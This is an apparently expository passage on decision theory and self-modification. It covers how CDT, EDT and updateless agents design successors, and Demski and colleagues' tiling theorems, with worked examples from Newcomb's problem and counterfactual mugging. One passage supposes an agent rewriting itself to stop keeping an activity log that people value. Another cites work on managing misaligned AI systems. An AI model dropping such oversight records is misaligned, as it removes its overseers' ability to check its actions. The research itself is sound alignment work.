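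The deadline for building a payer depends on what the parent knows. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, notes that an agent can still gain by committing to pay long after the coin has landed, as long as it doesn't know the result. The same is true of mathematical facts. If Omega's game depends on whether the trillionth digit of pi is even, a parent that hasn't calculated the digit may build a payer. Once the parent has calculated it and knows Omega will ask for money, it has no reason to.

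Building a successor therefore amounts to committing to a whole policy for the future. The parent can't foresee every game its successor will meet, but it can build the successor to always do what the parent would have committed to if it had known about the problem at the time. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls the result "Son of X", where X is the parent's decision theory, and says that an agent that modifies itself this way becomes its own Son of X. Such a broad commitment may be hard to interpret. It may fit an unforeseen situation badly, just as a board game player who plans several moves ahead can discover that one of them is illegal.

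### Son of CDT

A CDT parent considers only what building a successor will cause. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the resulting successor as an agent that treats the moment of its own creation as special. The successor acts as if it controls whatever is logically correlated with its actions, but only if that thing is causally downstream of its creation. It cooperates with a predictor only if its creation could have affected the prediction.

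Suppose a parent builds a successor at noon, and that evening the successor faces Newcomb's problem with an opaque box and a 99% accurate predictor, Omega. If Omega examines the finished successor at 1 p.m. and then decides whether to fill the large box, the parent's design can influence the prediction. A one-boxer wins $990,000 on average and a two-boxer $11,000, so the parent builds a one-boxer.

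Suppose Omega examined the parent at 11 a.m., predicted what kind of successor it would build, and filled the box only if it predicted a one-boxer. At noon, the parent regards the contents as settled, so it values a two-boxer at $1,000 more than a one-boxer and builds the two-boxer. Omega has almost certainly predicted this and left the box empty, so the successor usually leaves with $1,000.

A CDT parent that wants money tries to build whichever successor will get richest. Omega has already made its forecast, so the parent calculates that switching to a one-boxer at noon won't put anything in the box. It would build a one-boxer if the arrival of a new agent made Omega forecast again, because the forecast that determines the box's contents would then come after the building.

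In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, an agent can similarly sign a contract that makes taking one box the better act. A CDT agent signs only if Omega hasn't yet made its prediction. Cooper and colleagues mention a predictor that bases its prediction on the agent's DNA at birth, so no commitment the agent makes during its life can affect the prediction.

Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the timing with a CDT agent that is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the agent will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the agent will get 2 instead of 1. If it misses this chance, neither agent will rewrite itself after the copying, even if given the chance, because neither can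 cause the other to do the same.

In general, Soares and Fallenstein find that a CDT agent at time t would modify itself to judge all later choices by the causal relations as they stood at t. It would then do well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began earlier. They think designers can't ignore the earlier problems, because anyone with the agent's original source code can create one. In a variant of the blackmail case, the researcher obtains this code and uses it to predict what the agent will do. The agent can still modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

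An agent that starts out using CDT won't modify itself to refuse blackmail. The researcher's forecast depends on the agent's original code, so later modifications can't change it. If the agent is sure the researcher predicted it would pay, it expects blackmail whatever it does now. Refusing would then cost $150 million and paying $100 million, so it would spend $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers can't rely on such a system to repair its own decision theory. The designers can still make the program refuse, since they write the original code before anyone can steal it.

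### Building as evidence

An EDT parent treats its choice of successor as evidence about the world. If Omega made its forecast at 11 a.m., building a one-boxer at noon is strong evidence that Omega expected one. The parent therefore values a one-boxer at $990,000 and a two-boxer at $11,000. A CDT parent reaches the same figures only when Omega makes its forecast after the successor is built. When the forecast comes first, the two parents disagree about which successor to build, just as CDT and EDT disagree about Newcomb's problem.

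An EDT parent can build a copy of itself as its successor if the large box is opaque, but if both boxes are transparent, it needs a successor that will take only the large one. Once the parent itself has seen the million, it builds a successor that takes both.

The two kinds of parent also build successors that behave differently in counterfactual mugging. *Disentangling four motivations* considers an Omega that made its prediction before the agent became updateless. Son of CDT refuses to pay, because becoming updateless can't have caused the prediction. Son of EDT may pay, because becoming updateless was evidence about the prediction.

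Son of EDT doesn't always apply EDT with its parent's probabilities. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example. Alice and Bob each build a successor, and each successor can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can build one that never pays, or one that applies EDT using Alice's probabilities. Bob has the same two options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to choose either. She is almost certain that two EDT successors would act alike. If she built the EDT successor, it would therefore calculate that paying is worth −$1 + ½ · $10 = $4, and would pay.

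But Alice doesn't think that her choice of successor is evidence about Bob's choice or about what his successor will do. To her, a successor that pays just loses $1, so she builds the one that never pays. The correlation that would persuade the successor is between the two successors' decisions, and Alice's own decision has no part in it. (The example assumes that nobody can observe or predict anyone on the other side. If each side could see what the other had built, Alice would prefer the successor that uses EDT.)

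Finnveden argues that an EDT parent generally wants its successor to benefit the agents whose choices were correlated with the parent's own. The parent may also want the successor to investigate which agents those were and adjust whom it helps. So even a successor that never reconsiders the parent's standpoint can have good reason to look for evidence.

### Three agents in a row

A successor may build a successor of its own. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be red, green, yellow or blue. Agent Q learns that the ball isn't red and builds agent R. R learns that the ball isn't green and builds agent S. S learns that the ball is blue, and Omega asks S for $100.

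Omega knew the colour from the start. Once all three agents exist, it works out whether the last one would pay if the ball were blue. If so, the agents lose $200 if the ball is red, gain $170 if it is green and gain $50 if it is yellow. Otherwise, nothing happens. All three agents care about the same pool of money. The value of a policy of paying depends on whose probabilities are used to calculate it.

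| Standpoint | Colours still possible | Expected gain from paying |
|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | Red, green, yellow, blue | −$20 |
| Q, when it builds R | Green, yellow, blue | +$40 |
| R, when it builds S | Yellow, blue | −$25 |
| S, when Omega asks | Blue | −$100 |

Q wants the last agent, S, to pay. If Q can determine how R will build, it makes R build a payer, although a refuser would be better by R's updated probabilities. S then hands over $100 because of the probabilities Q had two stages earlier. An agent that built Q before any observation would have ordered a refusal, but there was no such agent, so the first row of the table does not affect S's choice. If Q could only build an ordinary updateful R, R would build a refuser. The last agent's choice follows the probabilities of the earliest builder that could fix the rule for every later stage.

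Successors inherit causal deadlines in the same way. According to Arbital, all the descendants of a Son of CDT treat the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote code as special. Suppose Q follows CDT and builds R at noon, Omega examines R at 1 p.m. to predict what the last agent will do in Newcomb's problem, and R builds S at 2 p.m. S will take one box, because Omega made the prediction after noon. An ordinary CDT agent in R's place would have built a two-boxer, because by 2 p.m. the prediction was in the past.

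The letters Q, R and S come from a comment on Dai's 2009 post. The commenter had an intuition that consistency requires more than this. If Q created R, then R should write S to decide by Q's beliefs, even if R's beliefs are different and even if R and S aren't sure who Q was. By the same intuition, an agent should treat its creators as it treats its past selves, because they are all stages of one computation. The commenter didn't know how to state this intuition in a form that could be proved or refuted. In the example with the ball, R defers to Q only if Q has built it to do so, because an R that is free to update calculates that deferring loses $25 on average.

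### Evidence already in hand

A popular argument for updateless design is that if updateful agents would rewrite themselves to stop updating as soon as they could, designers might as well build them updateless from the start. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* summarizes this argument before criticizing it.

The argument gives a designer a reason to build a successor that won't reweigh situations in light of later evidence, but not to discard evidence the designer already has. An updateful parent that has seen tails builds a successor that refuses to pay, and doesn't wish it had built anything else. *Disentangling four motivations* draws the same limit for an agent "born into" a problem, since becoming a Son of X after meeting Omega doesn't justify paying. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* uses this asymmetry to argue against building AI systems that start from a prior much less informed than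 their designers' beliefs.

For a person, it is less clear which beliefs should be fixed. In the comments on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, DiGiovanni, the post's author, recommends becoming updateless with respect to one's beliefs at the time of the change. Dai replies that people don't run a well-defined decision theory that would settle the matter. Someone who is still unsure about updatelessness might resolve to use today's beliefs if they are ever convinced. Once convinced, they might reflect that they would have made the same resolution at 15 if they had heard of the idea, and go back to the beliefs they had then.

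DiGiovanni answers that this would correct a mistake only from the standpoint of a hypothetical earlier self, which he doesn't occupy. Dai also finds it strange that updating could be correct if most future agents will have descended from ones that gave it up. DiGiovanni sees nothing strange in this, because those agents' predecessors will have bound them not to update, and he has no such predecessor.

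## Can an updateless agent be proved to trust its successors?

An updateful agent that expects to meet predictors has a reason to rewrite itself. An updateless agent seems to have none, because it already responds to each observation as it would have committed to respond in advance. But Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof that updateless decision theory tiles, more than fifteen years after Dai proposed it. *Understanding Trust* sketches three theorems, each under different assumptions.

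Earlier work on tiling mostly concerned agents that reason by proof. By Löb's theorem, a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. An agent that reasons by proof therefore can't vouch in general for the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove that any such agent tiles.

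### Rewriting as an act

Demski and colleagues treat a policy as a list of policy-points, each pairing one observation with the agent's response to it. An observation includes the agent's memories, so the same robot has different observations on Monday and Tuesday.

An act is self-modifying if performing it forces certain policy-points into the policy. For example, a robot might solder its circuits on Monday so that it will pay if Omega asks for money on Tuesday. Every self-modifying act has an ordinary lookalike that an outside observer can't tell apart from it, which in this case is pretending to use the soldering iron.

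The effective policy describes how the robot will behave once any rewriting has taken effect. To find it, one replaces each self-modifying act with its lookalike, writes the forced responses into the policy, and repeats until no self-modifying acts are left. If the robot solders itself on Monday, its effective policy is to wave the soldering iron on Monday and pay on Tuesday.

This procedure must give a single answer, so Demski and colleagues exclude problems in which rewrites undo each other in an endless loop. They also assume that rewriting always works and that its effect doesn't depend on the previous policy. An agent is then content with its later stages if it never strictly prefers a self-modifying act to every ordinary one.

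### Red and green buttons

Let E[u | o→a] be the expected utility, by the prior, on the supposition that the agent responds to observation o with act a. The two versions of updateless decision theory are:

UDT 1.0: after observing o, choose the act a with the highest E[u | o→a].

UDT 1.1: choose the policy π with the highest E[u | π], then respond to every observation as π prescribes.

Both rules use the prior throughout. Dai moved from the first, UDT 1.0, to the second in 2010 after noticing that an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself.

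Suppose an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or a green button. The experimenter then erases the agent's memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules both times it chooses.

UDT 1.1 compares complete policies and presses green twice. UDT 1.0 considers one press at a time, so its choice depends on what it expects from the other press. If the agent is 80% confident that the other press will be red, and its present choice is no evidence about the other, green has an expected value of $2 and red $4, so it presses red. The same reasoning applies at both presses, so the agent collects $5 and its prediction of red proves correct. With these payoffs, red has the higher expected value whenever the agent thinks the other press is more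 than two-thirds likely to be red.

This problem arises only because the agent knows which press it is making. If it couldn't tell the two presses apart, it would have to choose the same response for both, and UDT 1.0 would choose green.

An agent in this position would like to rewrite itself, because if it could press green the first time and force its second press to be green, it would expect $10 instead of $4. UDT 1.0 therefore doesn't tile in every problem, even though the agent is updateless at both presses.

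### Assuming that the agent coordinates

No agent tiles in an environment that pays it to change. If someone offers $1,000,000 to any agent that stops using UDT, a UDT agent will stop. Every tiling theorem must therefore assume that the environment is fair. Demski and colleagues take their definition of fairness from Yudkowsky. Under this definition, an environment may punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

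The first version of this assumption is Policy Fairness, under which two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Theorem 1 is that, given Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification. The proof is that any self-modifying policy has an effective policy, which contains no self-modification and produces the same behaviour. The two are equally good by Policy Fairness, so the self-modifying policy can't be better than every ordinary one.

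Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything the agent will ever do, so no stage has to rely on a later stage's judgement. A powerful agent couldn't work this way in practice, since it would have to plan for every possible observation in advance. The theorem also doesn't help with the Vingean principle, under which a parent has to approve a successor whose actions it can't predict.

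UDT 1.0 is more realistic in this respect because it chooses each response only after the observation arrives. By Theorem 2, it never strictly prefers a self-modifying act, given Policy Fairness and a further assumption, Policy Coordination. Suppose some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows. Policy Coordination then requires the agent to judge each response in that policy, taken by itself, to be at least as good as its own response.

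The button problem violates this assumption. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but an agent that expects itself to press red judges each green press worse than a red one.

To prove Theorem 2, suppose the agent strictly prefers soldering its circuits to every ordinary act. Its policy then includes soldering. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy, in which it only pretends to solder, is just as good as this one. By Policy Coordination, the agent must judge pretending to solder at least as good as soldering, which contradicts the supposition.

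The proof is valid, but it assumes something close to its conclusion. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself because the theorem assumes the agent believes its decisions are good, not because of anything the agent knows about how it makes them.

### Theorem 3, step by step

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from five other assumptions. Under Limited Self-Modification, each act of rewriting fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be another act of rewriting. Each remaining assumption justifies a step in a chain of inequalities.

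Let o₁ be the present observation and o₂ a later one. Let m be a self-modifying act that forces response f to o₂, and let m̂ be its lookalike. In the steps below, a is any ordinary act at o₁ and b is any response to o₂. For example, suppose the robot considers on Monday whether to modify itself so that it must pay in Tuesday's counterfactual mugging. With Nesov's figures, a robot that will pay has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior.

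1. E[u | o₁→m] = E[u | o₁→m̂, o₂→f]. This is Fine-Grained Fairness. Soldering in the payment is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then paying anyway, so both are worth $4,950.

2. E[u | o₁→m̂, o₂→f] ≤ maxₐ E[u | o₁→a, o₂→f]. The lookalike is one of the ordinary acts, so the best ordinary act is at least as good.

3. maxₐ E[u | o₁→a, o₂→f] ≤ V, where V is the value of the best pair of acts (a, b). The forced response is only one of the possible responses. If the robot had considered soldering in a refusal, worth $0, this step would raise the figure to $4,950.

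4. V ≤ maxₐ E[u | o₁→a, o₂→B], where B stands for "the later response in the best pair, whichever that is". This is Faith in Joint Argmax. The agent may not know which act B is, but it must expect at least V from doing it.

5. The agent is certain that B is also the response UDT 1.0 would pick on considering o₂ alone. This is Action Coordination. The mugging satisfies it, because UDT 1.0 pays. The button problem violates it if the agent expects red from itself, because UDT 1.0 then picks red and the best pair is green and green.

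6. The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 at o₂. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure. Supposing that it will do so therefore adds nothing to what it already believes, and the right side of step 4 reduces to maxₐ E[u | o₁→a].

Together the steps give

E[u | o₁→m] ≤ maxₐ E[u | o₁→a]

so some ordinary act is always at least as good as rewriting. On Monday the robot can leave its circuits alone and still expect $4,950.

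In an example this small, the robot can work out that it will pay on Tuesday. The theorem is more useful when an agent can't predict its later act, because the proof requires it to know only the rule by which it will choose. The agent can then approve the choice without predicting it, as the Vingean principle calls for.

Theorem 4, an earlier variant in an appendix to the paper, requires the best response to one observation to stay the same whatever the agent does after another. That condition fails in the button problem even for an agent confident of pressing green twice, because red would be the better response if the other press were red. Action Coordination requires only that the separate choice match the best pair, so an agent like this one can satisfy it.

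### When the later stage updates

Now suppose the robot is updateless on Monday but updateful on Tuesday. Omega's rules haven't changed, so paying is still worth $4,950 by the prior, and the first five steps go through as before. But at step 6, the robot knows that its later stage won't follow UDT 1.0. After seeing tails, that stage will maximize E[u | o₂, b] instead, so it will refuse to pay. Leaving its circuits alone is therefore worth $0 to the robot on Monday, and it would spend up to $4,950 on the soldering. The theorem's conclusion is false in this case, so no other proof could establish it.

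The proof can still cover many updateful successors. Where the agreement result holds, an updateful later stage picks the same response as UDT 1.0, and a parent that knows this can complete step 6. So the theorem doesn't show that a trustworthy successor has to be updateless.

The theorem also doesn't show that every parent will trust an updateless successor. Both stages in the theorem calculate with the same prior, even though the earlier one has already observed o₁. An updateful parent that has seen the coin land tails would spend up to $100 to undo the soldering that makes a robot pay. The proof requires the parent and successor to use the same standard, and using UDT at every stage is one way to ensure that.

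### How demanding the assumptions are

The conclusion rules out a strict preference for rewriting, but not indifference. In the mugging, soldering in the payment and doing nothing are both worth $4,950, so the robot could do either. This matters if people care about something the agent doesn't. For example, an agent that doesn't value keeping a log of its activities might rewrite itself to stop keeping one, and the theorem wouldn't exclude this. Requiring the agent to leave itself unchanged when it is indifferent would help.

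A small doubt can also break a tie. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that it will malfunction on Tuesday and refuse, and Omega would foresee this, doing nothing is worth $4,900.50, and a rewrite that is sure to work is worth $49.50 more. Knowledge of Decision Procedure excludes this case by requiring certainty.

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax one of the proof's main weaknesses. They compare it to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and say it almost violates the Vingean principle. The agent may overestimate its later choice but must not underestimate it.

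Suppose an agent expects 90 units of utility from a coastal route and 60 from a mountain route, but thinks there is a 20% chance that it will get the calculation wrong and take the mountain route. It then expects 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84 units from leaving the choice for later, so it would give up as much as 6 units to commit to the coastal route now. Briggs calls this self-doubt. An agent with limited computing power will often have good reason to doubt itself, and so will have a reason to rewrite itself no matter how updateless it is.

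The proof also has the agent form expectations about its own expectations. Ordinary probability theory can't handle this without risking contradictions. Paul Christiano and others have proposed a framework that avoids them, but no real computer could implement it.

Demski and colleagues acknowledge that Limited Self-Modification is a severe restriction. They think it can be relaxed a good deal, though perhaps not completely for an agent that learns from experience. Such an agent can't learn how well a permanent change turns out, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences.

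The restriction also rules out handing decisions to a program whose moves the agent can't foresee, because each rewrite installs a particular, known response. In the theorem, the agent can be uncertain about its own later choices but not about the alternatives to them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a programmer deciding whether to let Deep Blue take over a game.

The fairness assumptions exclude environments that treat agents differently because of how they think. Fine-Grained Fairness also excludes environments where it matters *when* the agent settles on a response, which seems less harmless than excluding a penalty for using Python. Finnveden illustrates this with Alice and Bob, whose successors can each pay $1 to send the other side $10.

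If Alice's successor decides for itself not to pay, that is evidence that Bob's successor won't pay either, so refusing is worth about $0. If Alice fixes the refusal in advance, her decision is no evidence about Bob's successor, which she expects to pay half the time, so refusing is worth $5. Leaving her successor free to pay is worth $4, so she prefers to fix the refusal.

Deciding early and deciding late can have different values for Alice even in a fair problem, although one could object that a fair problem shouldn't distinguish between two ways of arriving at the same policy. People who write an AI system's code probably reason much like other people, while the system may reason more like other AI systems, so the programmers' decisions and the system's decisions can be evidence about quite different things.

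### Earlier probabilistic attempts

Other researchers had looked for a tiling theorem using logical inductors, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. An inductor works like a market in which simple trading programs bet on the statements, and it sets prices so that no efficient trader can exploit them indefinitely.

Sam Eisenstat found a restricted result for an agent that chooses between two acts each turn and uses an inductor to estimate their value. In the long run, this agent judges its own future choices to be at least as good as any other sequence of acts it can efficiently calculate in advance. The guarantee covers a fixed number of turns.

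These limits exclude most of the successors anyone would want to build. The agent has no grounds for comparing itself with a program that reacts to its surroundings or does as much computation as the agent. The result also treats utility as a fixed function of the acts. An agent can then look back and calculate what a different act would have earned with everything else unchanged, so it learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

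*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, which a researcher using the name Diffractor posted in 2018, drops the limit on the number of turns. At each turn, the agent chooses an act and the program that will make the next choice. If four assumptions hold and the agent breaks ties in favour of its present method, an agent that maximizes expected utility will choose a successor that does the same at every turn.

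Diffractor's first assumption is that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I do" as from the particular act it will choose. A CDT agent can violate this assumption. Suppose a powerful predictor wins a coin from the agent whenever it correctly guesses whether the agent will pick heads or tails. After many losses, a CDT agent thinks each side has a 50% chance of winning, yet expects to lose overall. An EDT agent expects to lose if it picks heads, if it picks tails, and overall, so its estimates agree. In Theorem 3, Faith in Joint Argmax similarly connects the value of an unnamed choice to the values of named ones.

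The post also assumes a fair environment. A predictor breaks this assumption if it works out what an expected utility maximizer would do and penalizes that act, even after the agent has changed itself into another kind of agent.

Another assumption, which Diffractor calls strategy stealing, is that the agent can calculate the next move of any program it might hand over to. Diffractor imagines an environment that rewards a dance the agent only half remembers. If another program can perform the dance and the agent can calculate its next move, the agent can copy that move and keep its own way of choosing. If the agent can't calculate the move, it may do better by handing over control, even though the environment is fair. The result therefore doesn't cover a parent that deliberately builds a successor more skilled than itself.

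The last assumption is about trust in later estimates. Diffractor's agent revises its probabilities between turns, so the proof has to connect what the agent will expect next turn with what it expects now, as van Fraassen's Reflection principle does. Theorem 3 avoids this problem by using one prior for both stages. Diffractor concedes that the assumption is false in general and relies on the agent having settled the fact that the estimate depends on by the next turn. A commenter doubted that the assumption was reasonable, and Diffractor later became less confident that it held even with this restriction.

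Diffractor also thought the proof unsatisfactory because it uses exact equalities, which a logical inductor reaches only in the limit. The argument also fails if the agent sometimes takes random actions, though without them it has little basis for estimating what untried actions would lead to. The post doesn't settle what the agent would do in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a later action affects the chance of an earlier observation. An updateful agent is most likely to want to rewrite itself in such cases.

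### Learning to trust one's own choices

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later paper that builds on Theorem 3, weakens the theorem's most demanding assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, so the error does not grow in the remaining steps, and a rewrite can look better than the best ordinary act by at most ε. In the example with the two routes, ε is 6.

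The paper then considers an agent that faces the same kind of decision many times. The agent learns according to a model that Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer published in 2023, in which it tests hypotheses that each consist of a recommended act and a promised reward. Under the paper's conditions, the agent's shortfall from the best pair of responses, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero. So do its average errors in the Action Coordination and Knowledge of Decision Procedure steps and its average preference for rewriting itself.

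An average of zero still allows occasional rounds in which the agent strongly wants to rewrite itself, as long as those rounds become increasingly rare. Occasional ordinary mistakes would hardly matter, but a single rewrite can be permanent.

One version of the result also requires the agent's response to one observation to be independent of its response to another. The paper shows why with an act that yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on the agent's other response, and an alternative that yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first act is better by 0.1 whatever the other response is. But if the agent always gives the worse other response when it chooses the first act, and the better one when it chooses the alternative, the first act yields 0.2 and the alternative 0.8. This has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the agent's other response in place of the predictor's forecast.

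An agent doesn't need independence if it commits to trying every combination of responses repeatedly, at ever longer intervals. This requires no irreversible rewrite, because the agent can try the lookalike act together with the response that the rewrite would have forced. Such experiments invalidate Diffractor's proof, but here they become so rare that they don't affect the long-run average. The method doesn't work for a decision the agent faces only once, such as a single counterfactual mugging.

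Demski has meanwhile worked on letting the stages communicate. In working notes on GitHub, abramdemski (2025) traces the idea to a suggestion by Scott Garrabrant and reports that the first proof sketch was wrong. The button problem suggests why communication might help. If the agent could leave itself a truthful note that it had pressed green, UDT 1.0 would press green on reading it. The agent could then expect $10 without forcing its second press, and would gain nothing by rewriting itself.

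The other stage in these proofs is always a version of the same agent, with the same prior. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, describes a project on trust in the updateful case. The project represents human scientific and philosophical progress with one logical inductor and the progress of AI with another, to study when one should trust the other.

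## Must a successor be updateless before its estimates can be trusted?

A parent often builds a successor because the successor will see evidence that the parent can't. The parent then wants to rely on the estimates the successor forms from that evidence. These estimates can be accurate and useful even when the parent doesn't want the successor to choose the action that looks best according to them.

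Suppose Omega has tossed the coin in counterfactual mugging and the successor has seen it land tails. A bystander who hasn't seen the coin offers an even bet of $100 on how it landed. The successor bets on tails and wins, as the parent would want. Omega then asks for $100, and an updateful successor refuses, although the parent wanted it to pay. The successor was certain in both cases that the coin had landed tails, and it was right.

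### Estimates and rules

A person can defer to an expert on one question without deferring on others. Dorst and colleagues mention someone who trusts a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out some old bananas. This person would let the forecaster make any decision whose outcome depends only on the weather. Similarly, a parent can defer to its successor about the coin and hand over every decision whose outcome depends only on the coin. These decisions include the bystander's bet but not Omega's request, because the request's payoff is policy-dependent.

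*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) applies Dorst and colleagues' theorem about Total Trust to delegating decisions to AI systems. The theorem assumes that the person and the system would face the same decisions. The paper then drops this assumption, since a more capable system has options that a person lacks and gets into situations that a person wouldn't. Someone who would trust the system with any given decision might still not delegate, because the system would face worse decisions than they would.

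Herrmann and colleagues focus on differences in ability, but a difference in decision rule can have the same effect. A two-boxer does at least as well as a one-boxer with any given pair of transparent boxes, but it rarely finds the large box full.

An agent with a bad decision rule may want to avoid even accurate evidence. In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, Maher considers acts that are evidence for something they don't cause. When this evidence might influence a later choice, CDT may recommend against using CDT for that choice. An agent that knows it will use CDT anyway may then prefer to avoid an observation it could make without giving anything up, because it now wants to prevent the way it would respond.

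### When updating does no harm

The parent needs to know which decisions it can leave to a successor that updates and then maximizes. The condition that counterfactual mugging fails provides the answer. Demski and colleagues derive it by splitting expected utility by observation:

E[u | φ] = Σₒ P(o | φ) · E[u | φ, o]

Here φ is the supposition that the successor responds to one observation, o₁, in a certain way. If φ has a negligible effect on the probabilities of the observations and on expected utility after the other observations, only the term for o₁ matters, and the response that looks best after updating is also best according to the prior.

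The same formula shows how much harm updating does when the condition fails. Let a and b be two responses to o₁. Write Pₐ(o) for the probability of observation o if the successor would respond with a, and Vₐ(o) for the expected utility after that observation, with similar notation for b. The parent's gain from a successor that chooses a instead of b is the sum of three amounts:

Gain at o₁: P_b(o₁) · [Vₐ(o₁) − V_b(o₁)]

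Gain elsewhere: Σ P_b(o) · [Vₐ(o) − V_b(o)], over the other observations

Gain from changed odds: Σ [Pₐ(o) − P_b(o)] · Vₐ(o), over all observations

An updateful successor considers only the gain at o₁. The table applies the formula to four earlier cases, assuming a perfect predictor for the mugging, a 99% accurate predictor for the boxes, and exactly $150 million in damage from the virus.

| Response the parent wants | Gain at o₁ | Gain elsewhere | Gain from changed odds | Total |
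|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't buy when the signature looks wrong | +$22,000 | $0 | $0 | +$22,000 |
| Pay in counterfactual mugging | −$50 | +$5,000 | $0 | +$4,950 |
| Leave the $1,000 when the large box is full | −$10 | $0 | +$979,020 | +$979,010 |
| Refuse the blackmailer | −$50 million | $0 | +$150 million | +$100 million |

Demski and colleagues' condition makes the gain elsewhere and the gain from changed odds negligible, but a parent can accept a weaker condition. The updateful choice is still right as long as these two gains don't outweigh the gain at o₁. For example, a donor who rewarded the museum for turning down suspicious paintings would create a gain elsewhere, but the buyer should turn them down anyway.

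A weak predictor gives the parent reason to want its successor to pay mainly when a small payment in one situation can earn a large reward in another. With a fair coin, the earlier condition for paying in a mugging reduces to 2q − 1 > c/B, where q is the predictor's accuracy, c the price and B the prize. If the prize is ten times the price, the predictor must be right more than 55% of the time. If the prize is only twice the price, the threshold rises to 75%, and if it is no larger than the price, even a perfect predictor gives the parent no reason to want its successor to pay.

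### A coin of unknown bias

The parent may want its successor to use some of its evidence and ignore the rest. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin may be biased, and every possible bias is equally likely at the start. Omega makes some demonstration tosses in front of the successor and then the official toss. Omega asks for $10 if the official toss lands heads, and pays $100 if it lands tails and the successor would have paid on heads.

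Let h be the probability that the official toss lands heads, given the demonstration. With this prior, if the demonstration gives k heads in n tosses, then h = (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession.

In Version A, when the official toss lands tails, Omega considers only how the successor would have responded after the demonstration it actually saw. A policy of paying after that demonstration is worth

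100 · (1 − h) − 10 · h = 100 − 110h

so the parent wants the successor to pay if h is below 10/11.

| Demonstration | h | Value of paying | What the parent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads in 8 tosses | 9/10 | +$1.00 | Pay |
| 9 heads in 9 tosses | 10/11 | $0 | Indifferent |
| 10 heads in 10 tosses | 11/12 | −$0.83 | Refuse |

In Version B, Omega takes into account every demonstration the successor might have seen. If the official toss lands tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the overall chance that the successor would have paid. The parent now wants the successor to pay even after ten heads in a row.

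In games with ten demonstration tosses, the chance that all ten land heads is 1/11, and the chance that all ten and the official toss land heads is 1/12. A policy of paying after ten heads therefore costs an average of 83 cents per game in both versions. In Version A, the policy earns $100 only when ten heads are followed by tails. This happens in one game in 132, so the policy brings in an average of 76 cents per game. In Version B, if Omega weights each demonstration by its prior probability, the policy adds 1/11 to the chance of a prize whenever the official toss lands tails. The official toss lands tails in half of all games, so the policy brings in an average of $4.55 per game.

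Demski and colleagues say that the demonstration is irrelevant in Version B because the coin is fair on average. If Omega weights each possible demonstration by its prior probability, this is true only because the price is low. At a price of $60, paying after ten heads would cost $5.00 per game and bring in $4.55, so the parent would want the successor to refuse. If Omega instead weights each demonstration by its probability given that the official toss lands heads, the demonstration is irrelevant at any price.

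In Version A, the successor should use the demonstration because Omega also uses it to work out what the successor would have done. In Version B, Omega averages over all possible demonstrations, so at a price of $10 the successor should ignore the one it saw. It shouldn't treat the result of the official toss as a reason to refuse in either version, because Omega doesn't hold that result fixed when it considers the successor's response. A fully updateful successor does treat the result as a reason to refuse, so it refuses in both versions, whatever the demonstration showed.

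In Version A with ten demonstration tosses, the best policy is worth about $45.08 per game. A successor that ignored the demonstration and always paid would earn $45.00, while an updateful one would earn nothing, so the decision rule matters far more here than the estimate. But if Omega asked for $100 instead of $10, always paying would be worth nothing on average, while paying only when the demonstration favoured tails would be worth about $22.73.

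The parent could get the estimate it needs for this policy from an updateful successor if the successor reported h before the official toss. After the toss, the successor's probability of heads is 100% or 0%. That is more accurate, but the parent can no longer use it to judge whether paying was a good policy after that demonstration.

### Environments that respond to a policy

Real predictors are much less reliable than Omega, and most don't announce an offer. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) nevertheless expect policy-dependent payoffs to be common wherever AI systems deal with people or with one another.

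Bell and colleagues' main example is a self-driving car. Suppose a company decides at random each day whether its test car will drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same either way. The test will probably favour careful driving, because the reduction in accidents outweighs the extra travel time. But once the company has sold many careful cars, people learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting in front of them and refusing to give way. Journeys take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The paper cites reports of people bullying cautious self-driving cars like this. The test could correctly estimate the effect of driving carefully for a day, but it would not measure how people respond once they expect the car to be careful.

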